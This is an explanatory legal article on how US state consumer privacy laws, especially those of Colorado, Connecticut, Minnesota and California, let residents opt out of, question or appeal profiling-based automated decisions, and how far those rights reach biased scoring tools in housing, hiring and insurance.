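# Rights over automated decisions in US state consumer privacy laws, and their use against biased AI tools

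## What state consumer privacy laws are and how they came to cover automated decisions

Comprehensive privacy laws are state statutes that govern how private organisations in the United States collect, use and share personal data, whatever their industry. Congress has not passed a federal equivalent. California enacted the first state law in 2018, and 22 other states have followed. Most of these statutes let residents tell an organisation not to use their data for profiling that feeds an important decision about them, a right that goes beyond privacy law's traditional concern with secrecy. Profiling is automated processing of personal data to evaluate, analyse or predict something about a person, such as whether they will pay their rent on time. A few states also let people question the result. The software behind such decisions can treat racial groups, or men and women, unequally, so these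 privacy rights also bear on a problem that civil rights statutes have traditionally handled.

Three hypothetical cases show where these rights might matter. A landlord rejects a man who applied for an apartment because his score from a tenant-screening service is below the landlord's cutoff. A woman applies for a job at a large employer whose hiring software ranks the candidates, and no recruiter reads far enough down the list to reach her name. A health insurer refuses to pay for a patient's three extra weeks in a rehabilitation hospital after an algorithm predicts that he should be well enough to go home. Each case involves an automated decision tool, which is software that scores, ranks, classifies or recommends people for a decision with serious consequences. None of the three people knows what data the tool used, or whether people of another race or sex with similar records did better.

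### Roles and rights

*Anatomy of a State Comprehensive Privacy Law* (Francis, 2025), a survey for the non-profit Future of Privacy Forum, classes a privacy law as comprehensive if it applies broadly across the economy and sets baseline rights and duties for personal data. A statute that covers only health data, such as Washington State's My Health My Data Act, does not qualify. Comprehensive laws bind private organisations and almost never government bodies.

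An organisation's duties depend on its role. A controller (a "business" in California's law) decides, alone or with others, why and how to use personal data. A processor, often a software vendor, handles the data on the controller's behalf and under its instructions. The landlord who decides to screen applicants and sets the cut-off is a controller. The screening company is a processor if it only runs the landlord's applicants through its system as instructed, but it may well be a controller itself if it keeps files on renters and decides what to do with them. Most duties, including answering the renter's requests, fall on controllers, while a processor mainly has to help the controller comply. The laws usually exempt small organisations, and a common threshold is handling the data of 100,000 state residents.

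These laws give rights to "consumers", meaning residents of the state acting in a personal capacity. Outside California, the term generally excludes people acting as employees or on business, so it may not cover job applicants.

A consumer typically has five rights against a controller:

- **Access:** to confirm that the controller is using her data, and to see it.
- **Correction:** to have inaccurate data put right.
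- **Deletion:** to have the data erased.
- **Portability:** to get a copy in a form she can take elsewhere.
- **Opt-out:** to stop the controller from selling her data, using it for targeted advertising, or using it for profiling that feeds certain decisions.

If the renter's state law covers both his landlord and the data behind the score, which the exemptions often prevent, he might use the access right to find an eviction on file that belongs to someone with the same name. He could then use the correction right to have it fixed. Iowa's law is now the only one of these laws without a correction right, since Utah added one in 2025. Neither right entitles him to learn how the software weighed the eviction or obliges the landlord to reconsider.

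The right to opt out bears more directly on the decision itself, but it helps only people who use it. *Understanding the Patchwork of U.S. State Consumer Privacy Laws* (Solove, 2026) classifies nearly all the statutes as "notice and choice" laws. Under this approach, organisations keep wide freedom over what data they collect and what they do with it, provided they publish a notice, and individuals may then object to some uses. Francis notes scholars' long-standing complaint that this puts an unrealistic burden on individuals. For example, a renter who first learns of the score when the landlord refuses him can no longer object before it is used.

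### The California and Washington models

California's law began as a ballot initiative, which its sponsors withdrew when the legislature passed a similar bill, the California Consumer Privacy Act, in June 2018. The rushed first version had no right of correction, no duty to assess risks and no special protection for sensitive data. Voters fixed much of this in November 2020 by approving a second initiative, the California Privacy Rights Act, which amended the first law and created a dedicated privacy agency. The second act left automated decisions to regulations, which the agency did not finish until 2025.

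The other model is the Washington Privacy Act, which Washington legislators introduced in 2019 and again in later years. It failed each time, largely because they could not agree on whether individuals should be able to sue. But the bill improved with each attempt, and other states took it up, starting with Virginia. Colorado and Connecticut then added stronger protections, some of them from California, so lawyers also call variants of the text the "Virginia model" or the "Connecticut model."

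Of the 19 comprehensive privacy laws on the books in 2025, 18 followed Washington's failed bill rather than California's enacted law. Those 18 covered about 108 million people, compared with 39 million under California's. Francis suggests that California's law changed too often to be easy to copy, and mentions coordinated lobbying for the Washington text as another possible cause.

Two differences between the models stand out for the three people. California's law covers data about employees and business contacts, while the Washington-style laws generally do not. The Washington-style laws also usually put the profiling opt-out in the statute, while California's legislators and voters left the details to an agency. In addition, a Washington-style law typically requires a controller to get a person's consent before using sensitive data, which includes racial or ethnic origin and health conditions,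 while California lets people limit its use afterwards.

State consumer privacy laws have begun to diverge. ArentFox Schiff's *New State Privacy Laws Signal Growing Partisan Divide* (2026), a law firm analysis, finds that Republican-led states are keeping Virginia's structure but widening exemptions and requiring fewer risk assessments, while Democratic-led states are adding categories of sensitive data and duties for particular technologies. The same right may therefore apply to quite different companies in different states.

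### A phrase from European law

Under Washington-style laws, the right to opt out of profiling covers only profiling "in furtherance of" decisions that produce "legal or similarly significant effects". The statutes usually list these as decisions about lending, housing, insurance, education, criminal justice, employment, healthcare and access to essential goods or services. The decisions about all three of the invented people appear to be on the list. Such a decision is called a significant decision here, although some newer statutes and bills use "consequential decision" or other labels.

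Francis traces the phrase to Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, which has applied since May 2018. The GDPR also supplied the terms "controller" and "processor" and much of the definition of personal data. Article 22 prohibits an organisation from making such a decision solely by automated means unless a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must offer human intervention and a chance to contest the outcome. The American statutes mostly allow the profiling until a resident objects, and only a few let her challenge the result.

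The terms these laws borrow from the GDPR can therefore mislead. Francis calls many of the similarities superficial and points out that the GDPR requires a legal ground for every use of personal data, while the Washington-style laws do not. A European insurer needs such a ground to run the patient's records through its algorithm, but an American insurer usually does not, and a state privacy law may not cover it at all.

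### Twenty-three states, or twenty-four

As of December 2026, 23 states have comprehensive privacy laws. That count comes from *CCIA Report Highlights Expanding State Privacy Regulation* (Jones, 2026), which a technology trade association published in mid-November. Byte Back (2026), a legal blog, counts 24. Jones names the four states that joined in 2026 as Oklahoma, Alabama, Louisiana and Vermont, which ended a lull of nearly two years.

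The extra state is Florida. Its Digital Bill of Rights mostly applies only to companies with more than $1 billion in global annual revenue that also earn at least half of it from online advertising, run a voice-controlled smart speaker service or operate a very large app store. Hardly any landlord, employer or health insurer fits that description, so 23 is the more useful number here, though it could rise soon. According to LexisNexis' *consumer privacy remains focus for state legislators*, bills in Massachusetts and Pennsylvania have moved between legislative chambers. ACLU of Massachusetts' *Lawmakers should finish what they started*, a campaign page, reports that both Massachusetts chambers have passed versions and that the final text is still under negotiation.

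Two of the 23 states, Iowa and Utah, give residents no right to opt out of profiling. The law firm Mayer Brown marks the right as absent in only those two states in its state-by-state tracker, and *The State of Privacy*, a comparison of the laws by the think tank ITIF, also finds no specific limits on profiling in either.

That leaves 21 states, 16 of which have a profiling opt-out in force today. The opt-out takes effect in California, Oklahoma and Louisiana on 1 January 2027, in Alabama on 1 May 2027 and in Vermont on 1 January 2028. California's privacy law is the oldest, but its opt-out for automated decisions had to wait for the agency's regulations.

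The main dates up to January 2027 are these:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2018 | California enacts the California Consumer Privacy Act |
| 2019 | Washington legislators introduce the Washington Privacy Act, which never passes |
| 1 January 2020 | The California Consumer Privacy Act takes effect |
| November 2020 | California voters approve the California Privacy Rights Act |
| 1 January 2023 | The California Privacy Rights Act and the Virginia Consumer Data Protection Act take effect |
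| 1 July 2023 | Colorado Privacy Act; Connecticut Data Privacy Act |
| 31 December 2023 | Utah Consumer Privacy Act |
| 1 July 2024 | Texas Data Privacy and Security Act; Oregon Consumer Privacy Act; Florida Digital Bill of Rights |
| 1 October 2024 | Montana Consumer Data Privacy Act |
| 1 January 2025 | Nebraska Data Privacy Act; Iowa Consumer Data Protection Act; Delaware Personal Data Privacy Act; New Hampshire's Expectation of Privacy Act |
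| 15 January 2025 | New Jersey Data Privacy Act |
| 1 July 2025 | Tennessee Information Protection Act |
| 31 July 2025 | Minnesota Consumer Data Privacy Act |
| 1 October 2025 | Maryland Online Data Privacy Act |
| 1 January 2026 | Indiana Consumer Data Protection Act; Kentucky Consumer Data Protection Act; Rhode Island Data Transparency and Privacy Protection Act |
| March to June 2026 | Oklahoma, Alabama, Louisiana and Vermont enact their laws |
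| 1 January 2027 | Oklahoma Consumer Data Privacy Act; Louisiana Data Privacy Act; amendments to Delaware's law; new rules on automated decisions in California and Colorado |

### Discrimination without race or sex in the data

American civil rights law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic such as race, sex or disability. For example, a landlord might accept a white renter with a score of 640 but refuse a Black renter with the same score because of his race. Disparate impact means that a neutral rule disproportionately harms a protected group without sufficient justification. For example, an employer might require every warehouse worker to be at least five feet eight inches tall, which excludes most women, even though nothing in the job calls for that height.

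A tool can produce either kind without receiving anyone's race or sex, because other data, which statisticians call proxies, can stand in for the missing characteristic.

Suppose the job applicant has a two-year gap in her career. Her rivals include 100 women and 100 men of equal ability. Thirty of the women and ten of the men have also spent more than a year out of work, many of the women to look after children. The employer trained its software on the records of past staff, in which people with gaps won fewer promotions, so the software ranks anyone with a gap at the bottom of the list. That leaves 70 women and 90 men under consideration. If gaps are a poor predictor of how well people do the job, the employer has a disparate impact problem, and it can't fix the problem by removing sex from the data, because the data never included it.

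The patient's case could also go wrong because of what the algorithm predicts. Suppose the insurer's developers used past spending on care to measure medical need. People who live far from a clinic or cannot afford the visits cost an insurer less, but they are no healthier. If these barriers are more common in one racial group, its members will appear healthier than they are, and the algorithm will recommend less care for them.

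Using a proxy can also be disparate treatment when someone chooses it for what it reveals, such as race. A landlord who wants no Black tenants could ask the screening company to deduct points for addresses in three mostly Black neighbourhoods. The software would use only ZIP codes, but the landlord's purpose makes this disparate treatment. If the software had picked out the same neighbourhoods from old payment records without anyone intending it, the renter's lawyer would normally have to argue disparate impact instead. The renter can't tell the two cases apart, because he sees only his own score and can't compare it with anyone else's.

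Consent rules for sensitive data do little about proxies such as ZIP codes or career gaps, because these are not ordinarily sensitive data. From January 2027, Delaware's amendments will extend the extra protection for sensitive data to what a company infers about a person, if the inference is "used to reveal or identify" a trait on the sensitive list, according to Delaware News, the state government's news service. Software that guesses applicants' ethnicity from their surnames would seem to be covered, but a ZIP code that happens to track race probably would not be, since nobody is using it to identify anyone's race.

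## Which decisions are covered: what is at stake and how much a human takes part

The right to opt out of profiling depends on how a company uses personal data, whatever kind it is, so it can cover proxies that consent rules miss, such as a ZIP code or a career gap. But the right applies only to the serious kinds of decision that the law lists, and in some states only when software makes most or all of the decision. Otherwise, the company does not have to honour an opt-out, even if its tool is badly biased.

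### What counts as profiling

Colorado's statute defines profiling as "any form of automated processing of personal data to evaluate, analyze, or predict" certain aspects of an identifiable person. The Colorado Department of Law's *Colorado Privacy Act Rules* repeat the definition and list those aspects as economic situation, health, personal preferences, interests, reliability, behavior, location and movements. The definition covers a simple points formula as well as a neural network. The renter's score predicts whether he will pay, which reflects his reliability and economic situation, and the insurer's algorithm predicts the patient's health.

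The job applicant's ranking fits Colorado's list less clearly, because the list does not mention skill or ability. Her lawyer would have to argue that a prediction of how well she would work is a prediction of her reliability or behaviour. The October draft of the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2024) avoids this difficulty because its definition also includes intelligence, ability, aptitude and performance at work.

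Some businesses objected that California's definition covers nearly all automated analysis of a person. The California Privacy Protection Agency answered in *FSOR Appendix B*, its published replies to comments on the revised rules, that the definition creates no duties on its own. An online shop that guesses a customer's taste in shoes is profiling her, but the rights over automated decisions apply only when someone uses a profile for a significant decision.

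### The list of significant decisions

Colorado residents can opt out of profiling "in furtherance of a decision that results in the provision or denial of" any of eight things listed in the Colorado Department of Law's rules. Connecticut had the same eight but removed one, effective July 2026. California's regulations cover five, and companies must comply with them from January 2027.

| Field | Colorado | Connecticut since July 2026 | California from January 2027 |
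|---|---|---|---|
| Financial or lending services | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Housing | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Education | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Employment | Yes | Yes | Yes, including pay and contract work |
| Healthcare services | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Insurance | Yes | Yes | No |
| Criminal justice | Yes | Yes | No |
| Essential goods or services | Yes | No | No |

Connecticut dropped "essential goods or services", a phrase that critics had long found ambiguous. For example, it was unclear whether a shop that sells food or clothing sells something essential (Byte Back, 2025). California left out three of Colorado's eight fields. According to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* (2025), a shorter list would "simplify implementation for businesses at this time", and the agency may revisit the list. The same document describes the definition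 as consistent with Colorado's approach, which somewhat overstates the similarity given the three omissions.

The omission of insurance could matter a great deal to a patient whose insurer won't pay for his last three weeks of rehabilitation. In California, he would have to argue that the insurer denied him a healthcare service. The insurer would reply that the hospital provides the service and the algorithm only decided who pays for it.

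California defines the fields it kept in more detail than the other two states do. Financial services include checking accounts, check cashing, money transfers and installment plans. Employment covers hiring, pay, bonuses, promotion, demotion, suspension, dismissal and the allocation of work to employees. Some commenters objected that delivery and ride-hailing platforms such as DoorDash and Uber constantly assign jobs by algorithm. The agency had already limited the work-allocation provision to employees, but it kept per-assignment pay, and the rules cover contractors' pay. Housing has a small exception for companies that rent out a place based only on whether it is vacant and the payment has gone through.

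### When is something provided or denied?

"Provision or denial" covers favourable outcomes as well as refusals, so a renter can object to profiling before he knows whether it will help or hurt him, and he doesn't have to prove afterwards that it hurt him. But the right applies only when someone provides or denies something on the law's list, and biased software can do harm without leading to either.

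Suppose a property company advertises a new building online, and the advertising system never shows the advert to a certain woman because it predicts that she will not click. Nobody has refused her an apartment, since she never asked for one. California's rules do not cover this case, because a significant decision "does not include advertising to a consumer". The agency also deleted the words "access to" from its definition, and those words might have given her an argument. In Colorado or Connecticut she could try to show that withholding the advert furthered a decision to deny her housing, but that looks difficult unless the adverts were the only way to find out about the building. She has a separate right to opt out of targeted advertising, which would stop the system from using her data to choose her adverts but would not oblige anyone to show her this one.

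The job applicant whose name no recruiter reached has a better case. Nobody formally rejected her, but her place on the list ended her chances. The phrase "in furtherance of" helps her because it covers profiling that contributes to a decision made later by someone else in the company. It is still uncertain whether a step on the way to the final choice counts as a decision in its own right. Byte Back calls these steps "pipeline decisions" and reports that people raised the issue while Colorado was writing its privacy rules, but the final rules never addressed it.

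California's published replies to comments do not settle whether preliminary steps are covered. One commenter welcomed the final definition because they read it as excluding "routine or preparatory steps", and the agency only noted the support. Another wanted an exemption for recruiters who use search terms to narrow a pool of candidates. The agency refused, saying its requirements would apply to search software that made a significant decision without human involvement. It did not explicitly say that narrowing a pool is such a decision, but the refusal would make little sense if narrowing a pool could never be one.

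A higher deposit is harder to classify. The landlord might accept the renter but, because of the score, demand two months' rent as a deposit instead of one. The decision still results in the provision of housing, so on a literal reading the profiling behind it is covered whatever the terms. The landlord would argue that the score affected only the price. California's list gives him some support because it includes "compensation" alongside job opportunities but has no matching term for rents or deposits. If he is right, landlords could use a tool to charge one racial group more than another, and those decisions would not be covered.

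### Decisions made on the controller's behalf

When a landlord uses a vendor's score, it can also be unclear who made the decision. A screening company might keep its own files on renters and sell the landlord a score labeled "decline". Connecticut's law used to cover only "decisions made by the controller". The landlord could claim that the vendor made the real decision, while the vendor could point out that it had refused nobody an apartment.

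Connecticut's legislature changed this in 2025. Since July 2026 the definition has included "any decision made by the controller, or on behalf of the controller". Byte Back interprets the new wording as covering pipeline decisions, including those a processor makes and the controller relies on. In *The Connecticut Data Privacy Act Gets an Overhaul (Again)*, a Future of Privacy Forum analysis, Kim (2025) also expects it to cover intermediate and non-final decisions.

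Under the amendment, a landlord must treat a decision that the screening company made for him as his own. The amendment does less to help a renter who takes his request to the screening company. That request may still fail, because a screening company that is a controller in its own right can argue that it makes no covered decision, since the landlord does not refuse tenants on its behalf. Colorado's wording leaves less room for this argument because it refers to a decision with certain results and does not specify who must make it.

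### From "solely automated" to "any automated decision"

The common text of the Washington-style laws omits the GDPR's limit to solely automated decisions and refers only to "decisions". Read literally, it covers a loan decision made by an officer who reads a score and then uses her own judgment, because the profiling still contributed to her decision.

Connecticut's opt-out originally kept the European limit and covered only profiling "in furtherance of solely automated decisions", so a company could avoid it by giving a person some part in the decision. The 2025 amendment replaced "solely" with "any", effective July 2026. Byte Back concludes that the amended right also applies when humans are involved, as it does in Colorado.

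That is the natural reading, but "any automated decision" may still be narrower than "any decision". One of the public comments published by the California Privacy Protection Agency argued that "automated decisionmaking" is a European term of art for decisions made with no human involvement, and that the dictionary supports the same reading. A Connecticut lender could similarly claim that a decision its loan officer really made is not automated. The history of the text weighs against the lender, because deleting "solely" would have achieved nothing if "automated" already meant "solely automated".

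### Colorado's three tiers

Colorado's privacy rules define three levels of human involvement in automated processing. "Solely Automated Processing" has "no human review, oversight, involvement, or intervention". In "Human Reviewed Automated Processing", a person looks at the results but doesn't meaningfully consider them, as when a clerk clicks "approve" on every one. In "Human Involved Automated Processing", a person meaningfully considers the data or the output and has "the authority to change or influence the outcome".

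As Byte Back explains, the tier of human involvement affects what a company must disclose and which rights it must provide. But the law still covers a tool that has a careful human reviewer. A company must assess profiling in advance when the profiling carries certain foreseeable risks, and the Colorado Department of Law applies that duty to all three tiers.

Colorado's separate 2026 statute on automated decisions uses a different test, which is whether the tool's output "materially influences" the decision.

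### California's test, and the wider drafts before it

California regulates automated decision-making technology (ADMT). The final definition, which Faegre Drinker's *CPPA Approves Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology, Risk Assessments, Cybersecurity Audits* (2025) quotes, covers any technology that runs computations on personal information and thereby replaces human decision-making, or "substantially" replaces it. A company substantially replaces human decision-making when it uses the output to decide "without human involvement". For human involvement to count, the reviewer must:

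- know how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision;
- review and analyse the output, along with any other information relevant to the decision;
- have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

A clerk who approves every result unread meets none of these conditions except perhaps the last, so California would treat his decisions as automated. California's dividing line therefore falls roughly between Colorado's human-reviewed and human-involved tiers. California requires the reviewer to look beyond the tool's output, while Colorado requires only meaningful consideration of the output. But meeting California's standard also removes more obligations, because the tool no longer counts as ADMT and the notice, opt-out and access rules for ADMT no longer apply to it.

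Several businesses asked the agency to relax the test. One proposal would have required only that a reviewer know how to analyse outputs when appropriate, without having to look at each result. Another would have replaced "relevant" information with "necessary" information. The agency rejected both, but confirmed that a reviewer need not study all the available information. It also declined to exempt calculators, spreadsheets and similar software unconditionally. They are exempt only if they do not replace human decision-making.

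The California Privacy Protection Agency started with a much broader definition. Its early fact sheet, *Draft Automated Decisionmaking Technology (ADMT) Regulations*, described ADMT as technology that makes decisions "or that a person relies upon to make a decision". The October 2024 draft covered technology that "substantially facilitate[s]" human decision-making, meaning that its output was "a key factor" in the human's decision. For example, it covered a tool that produced a score a reviewer used as a primary factor.

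Two examples in that draft showed when using a spreadsheet would count as ADMT. In the first, a company analyses its best managers' data to find their common traits, then promotes junior staff who share them. This would have counted because the calculation determines who is promoted. In the second, a manager totals the scores that colleagues gave each junior employee and uses the totals to decide whom to promote. This would not have counted because the spreadsheet only organises human judgments. The final rules contain neither example.

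The agency narrowed the rules in May 2025 by changing "facilitate" to "replace". It said it wanted to focus on a higher-risk use and bring California closer to other jurisdictions. It also faced political pressure. Bloomberg Government's *California’s ADMT Regulations Reshape the AI Business Landscape* reports that Governor Gavin Newsom had urged caution to avoid stifling the AI industry. The board adopted the rules on 24 July 2025. According to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *CCPA Updates, Cybersecurity Audits, Risk Assessments, Automated Decisionmaking Technology (ADMT)*, they took effect on 1 January 2026, and companies must comply with the ADMT part a year later.

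The human-involvement exemption was a policy choice that the law did not require. When a commenter argued that the agency could regulate only fully automated systems, the agency replied that the legislation gives it authority over automated decision-making technology and does not limit that authority with the word "solely". The agency has reserved the option of revisiting the exemption.

### One hiring process under each test

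Suppose 400 people apply for a job. Software scores and ranks them, a recruiter opens the top 40 applications and picks ten people to interview, and a manager hires one. Three of the unsuccessful applicants have different experiences:

- Ana ranks 210th, and nobody opens her application.
- Ben ranks 30th. The recruiter opens his file, sees the score and closes it.
- Carla ranks 12th. The recruiter understands how the scoring works, reads her whole application, considers overruling the software and decides not to interview her.

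The Colorado and Connecticut privacy laws largely exclude job applicants, so for those states the table only shows how the laws' wording would apply to a decision like this one.

| Test | Ana, never read | Ben, glanced at | Carla, properly read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connecticut before July 2026: "solely automated" | Covered, if her exclusion counts as a decision | Probably not covered | Not covered |
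| Connecticut now: "any automated decision" | Covered | Covered | Probably covered |
| Colorado privacy rules | Solely automated | Human reviewed | Human involved |
| California's October 2024 draft: "key factor" | Covered | Covered | Covered if the score was a key factor |
| California's final rules | Covered, if her exclusion counts as a decision | Covered | Not covered |

Ana's result depends on whether the hiring process counts as one decision or as a separate decision about each applicant. An employer that describes it as a single decision to hire one person out of 400 can point to two humans who took part, but no human took part in the decision about Ana. Her view that each applicant's decision is separate is more convincing, because a right that belongs to each individual is of little use if a recruiter's attention to someone else's application can cancel it. That view also fits the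 agency's refusal to exempt recruiters' search software.

The software may have marked Carla down for a career gap that has nothing to do with the job, and the recruiter may have relied heavily on that score. She could have had rights against the tool under California's 2024 draft, but she has none under the narrower final rules because the recruiter did everything the test requires.

### Does a human in the loop justify an exemption?

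The case for exempting Carla's decision rests on four premises. Automated decisions are riskier when no human takes part. A capable reviewer will catch the software's mistakes, including biased ones. Companies will judge honestly whether their own reviewers meet the standard, or a regulator will find out if they don't. And the burden of covering every decision that software informs would outweigh the benefit.

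Risk is plausibly higher without a human, because a reviewer can notice that an eviction record belongs to another man with the same name, and software may have no way to do so. Companies also have a reasonable argument in principle for limiting the opt-out, since someone who opts out of an automated decision presumably wants a person to decide, and Carla already had one. That argument is much weaker as a reason to excuse a company from telling her that it used a score, or from checking whether the scores are biased.

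Most of the dispute is about whether reviewers catch biased recommendations. Opponents of the narrower California definition told the agency that people tend to over-rely on automated systems (automation bias) and that human oversight had not prevented patterns of bias before. They also said that the people who oversee a new tool often lack the expertise to check it. They wanted the rules to guarantee reviewers enough time and resources, and to require developers to explain a tool's logic to reviewers. The agency replied that analysing an output already includes devoting the necessary time to it, and that existing law prohibits discrimination with or without ADMT. It did not answer the claim that reviewers who have time and authority may still defer to the software. Neither side offered a measurement of how often reviewers overrule a biased score.

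Even a reviewer who does not defer to the software can miss disparate impact, because it is a pattern across many people and she sees one person at a time. In the earlier example of the career gaps, the software pushed 30 women and ten men to the bottom of the list. A recruiter who reviewed four of those 40 applications would, on average, see three women and one man, which would not prove bias. Each application would show a real gap and a correspondingly low score. She could understand the software, read every page and have full authority to overrule it, and still find no single decision that looked wrong. The bias shows up only when someone compares rejection rates for all the women and all the men, and California's human-involvement test does not require that comparison.

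Reviewers also can't correct decisions about applicants they never see. If the software chooses which 40 applications reach the recruiter, even a perfectly fair recruiter can correct only its judgments about those 40 applicants.

An employer that wants to avoid California's rules could ask a recruiter to click through the 360 unread applications in a four-hour afternoon, at 40 seconds each. The agency insists that such tactics will not work. It calls human involvement a "performance-based standard", so whether a company is exempt depends on what the reviewer actually does, and a company that wrongly declares itself exempt is breaking the law. But the definition sets no minimum time, and 40 seconds might be enough for an application that lacks a required licence. A company that considers itself exempt also sends no ADMT notice, so applicants are unlikely to know that they have grounds to complain.

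Commenters warned the agency about New York City's Local Law 144, which regulates automated tools in employment decisions. They alleged that businesses had avoided the law by keeping a minimal human role in the process. In its reply, the agency defended the wording of its own rule and did not discuss New York's experience. The allegation does not show how many employers did this, but companies in California also have an incentive to do it, because a company that can show it has a qualified reviewer avoids three sets of ADMT duties.

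The cost argument is stronger for some tools than for others. Businesses complained that even the final definition could cover decades-old software for routine bonuses or staff performance, and some wanted to limit the rules to machine learning systems that make final decisions. Lenders warned that they might have to return to manual underwriting, which they described as potentially inaccurate. Their concern is serious because a human loan officer can also be biased, and replacing a score with her judgment does not guarantee a fairer result. But if human judgment is too unreliable to replace the software, it is hard to see why a human's presence should be enough to exempt it from the rules.

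## The right to opt out of an automated decision

A resident can tell a company not to use profiling in a decision the law covers. The request has to arrive in time, and someone then has to make the decision another way. State laws have fairly detailed rules about the request but very few about the decision that follows.

### From notice to appeal

People need to know about profiling before they can opt out of it. The Colorado Department of Law requires a controller's privacy notice to list the decisions for which it uses profiling, the kinds of data involved, the logic in plain language and the role of any humans. If anyone has evaluated the system for accuracy, fairness or bias, the notice must give the outcome. It may leave out trade secrets. The controller must also offer a clear and conspicuous way to opt out at or before the time of the profiling, so a Colorado landlord who scores applicants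 should put the choice on or near the application form.

Suppose the renter applies for an apartment in Minnesota, and the state's law covers both the landlord and the data. The official text, the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Consumer Personal Data Rights*, lets him send a request at any time, as long as he specifies which right he is using. The landlord can't make him open an account first, but may require him to use one he already has. The landlord doesn't have to check who sent the request. A landlord with reasonable, documented grounds to think a request is fraudulent may reject it, but must explain why.

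The landlord must comply "as soon as feasibly possible", and within 45 days at most. A landlord who can skip the score with one click would find it hard to justify waiting even a week. But software can score an applicant in minutes, and the landlord can refuse him the same afternoon, so another tenant might have moved in before the 45 days are up. The renter therefore does best to send his request before he applies.

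To comply with an opt-out, the controller must stop using the person's data for the profiling. In Colorado, it must also keep a record of the request and tell its processors to stop, so the landlord's screening vendor can't keep scoring the applicant for him. The landlord may keep the application. Neither state's opt-out provisions require him to reopen a decision he has already made.

If a Minnesota landlord refuses to honour the opt-out, he has 45 days to give the renter his reasons and explain how to appeal. The appeal goes to the landlord's own organisation and covers only the refusal to honour the opt-out, not the decision about the apartment. He must answer the appeal in writing within 45 days, which he can extend by 60 if he reasonably needs to, and tell the renter how to complain to the state attorney general. A landlord who used all the time allowed could take 150 days to give a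 final refusal.

### What happens instead

Minnesota's section on these rights contains nothing about how the landlord must decide once he can't use the score. He might read the application himself and phone the applicant's previous landlord, or he might set the application aside and rent to someone who did not object.

Washington-style laws generally forbid companies to punish people for using their privacy rights, for example by denying them a service. A landlord who rejected everyone who opted out would therefore have a weak legal position. He would reply that he isn't punishing them, because he rejects all applicants he can't assess, including those who leave the income box blank. The renter has the better argument, because the right to opt out is useless to people who want the apartment if using it automatically disqualifies them. But the laws don't explicitly require landlords to consider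 applicants who opt out, so the renter would be asking a regulator to infer that duty.

Even if he won that argument, review by hand might be too slow. If a landlord scores most applicants by software in a minute and reads the other applications only on Fridays, the best apartments will be gone before he reads them. The patient in the rehabilitation hospital has the same problem, since his insurer might take two weeks to review his stay by hand when only three weeks of it remain.

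California comes closest to promising an alternative to the automated decision. From January, a company must tell people in advance what process it will use instead if they opt out. The California Privacy Protection Agency added this requirement after public comments, so that people would know the consequences before choosing. A duty to describe an alternative implies that one exists, and the rules also ban retaliation, but they don't require the alternative to be quick, thorough or fair.

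### When a Colorado company may refuse

In Colorado, whether a company has to honour a request depends on the three tiers of human involvement described earlier. It must honour the request if the processing is solely automated or only human-reviewed, and it may refuse if the processing is human-involved. A company that refuses on this ground must tell the person:

- which decision the profiling feeds;
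- what categories of data it uses;
- the logic of the profiling, in plain language;
- what the human does;
- how the profiling enters into the decision;
- the benefits and potential consequences of the decision;
- how to correct or delete the data.

The company can link to its privacy notice if the information is there, and most of it should be. A renter who asks and is refused may therefore learn little that he couldn't have read beforehand. The last item could still help him a good deal if it lets him correct the mistaken eviction record before the landlord decides. The list doesn't include the results of any bias evaluation, so he would have to look for those in the notice.

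Colorado is stricter about data that a company collected for another purpose. Suppose a landlord has kept records of rent payments only to run his accounts, and wants to use software to predict from them which tenants' leases he should not renew. If the new use is neither reasonably necessary to the original purpose nor compatible with it, he must get each tenant's consent first. He cannot profile tenants who ignore the request, whereas under an opt-out he could profile anyone who had not objected.

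A separate Colorado statute on automated decisions, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, will let people ask for human review after an adverse outcome. According to *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, the statute does not address how this review fits with the existing opt-out. The firm hopes the attorney general will clarify the point in new rules. Until then, a company subject to both laws would be wise to offer the opt-out before the decision and the review after it.

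### California's notice and opt-out

The California Office of Administrative Law gave California's rules final approval on 22 September 2025 (*Notice of Approval of Regulatory Action*, 2025). From 1 January 2027, the California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026) require companies that use ADMT for significant decisions to give people a "Pre-use Notice" before or when they collect the data for the tool. A company that already holds the data for another purpose must give the notice before running it through the tool.

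The notice must explain the company's specific purpose for using the automated system, and "to make a significant decision" is too vague. It must also cover the categories of data that affect the output, the type of output, how the company uses that output, and how to opt out or ask for an explanation afterwards. Companies can leave out trade secrets and details that would help fraudsters. They can also combine the notice with the one they already give when they collect personal data, though this may make it easier to miss.

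A person can opt out without having an account or proving her identity. The company must offer at least two ways to make the request, and if it deals with people online, one must be a form that opens from a link in the notice. A cookie banner is not enough. The company may let people choose which uses of ADMT to accept if it also offers a single option to refuse them all. After someone opts out, the company must wait at least 12 months before asking her to change her mind.

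If someone opts out before the tool has started processing their data, the company must not start. If they opt out later, the company has 15 business days to stop and to pass the request on to its vendors. An earlier draft of the rule also barred the company from using or keeping data that the tool had already processed. The California Privacy Protection Agency deleted that sentence as unnecessary because, in its view, a company that has stopped processing the data with the tool can't use or keep it anyway. A renter who opts out the day after the software scores him can therefore argue that the landlord must ignore the score. But he would have to rely on the agency's explanation, because the rule only requires the landlord to stop processing his data with the tool.

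### The exceptions in California

In California, a company doesn't have to offer an opt-out if it lets people appeal the decision to a human reviewer. This exception covers every kind of significant decision. Two other exceptions cover only certain decisions about work and education, and a company that qualifies for one of them doesn't have to offer an appeal either.

| Decision | Appeal instead of an opt-out? | Neither, if the tool works and does not unlawfully discriminate? |
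|---|---|---|
| Lending, housing, healthcare | Yes | No |
| Hiring, admission to a course | Yes | Yes, if the company uses the tool only to assess ability to perform |
| Allocation of work, pay | Yes | Yes, if the company uses the tool only for that |
| Promotion, demotion, suspension or dismissal of staff | Yes | No |
| Diplomas, suspension or expulsion of students | Yes | No |

To use the appeal exception, a company must appoint a reviewer who understands the tool's output and has the authority to overturn the decision. The reviewer must analyse the output and consider any supporting information the person sends. The company has 45 days to respond, or 90 if it explains the delay. The rules do not require a landlord to hold an apartment during that time.

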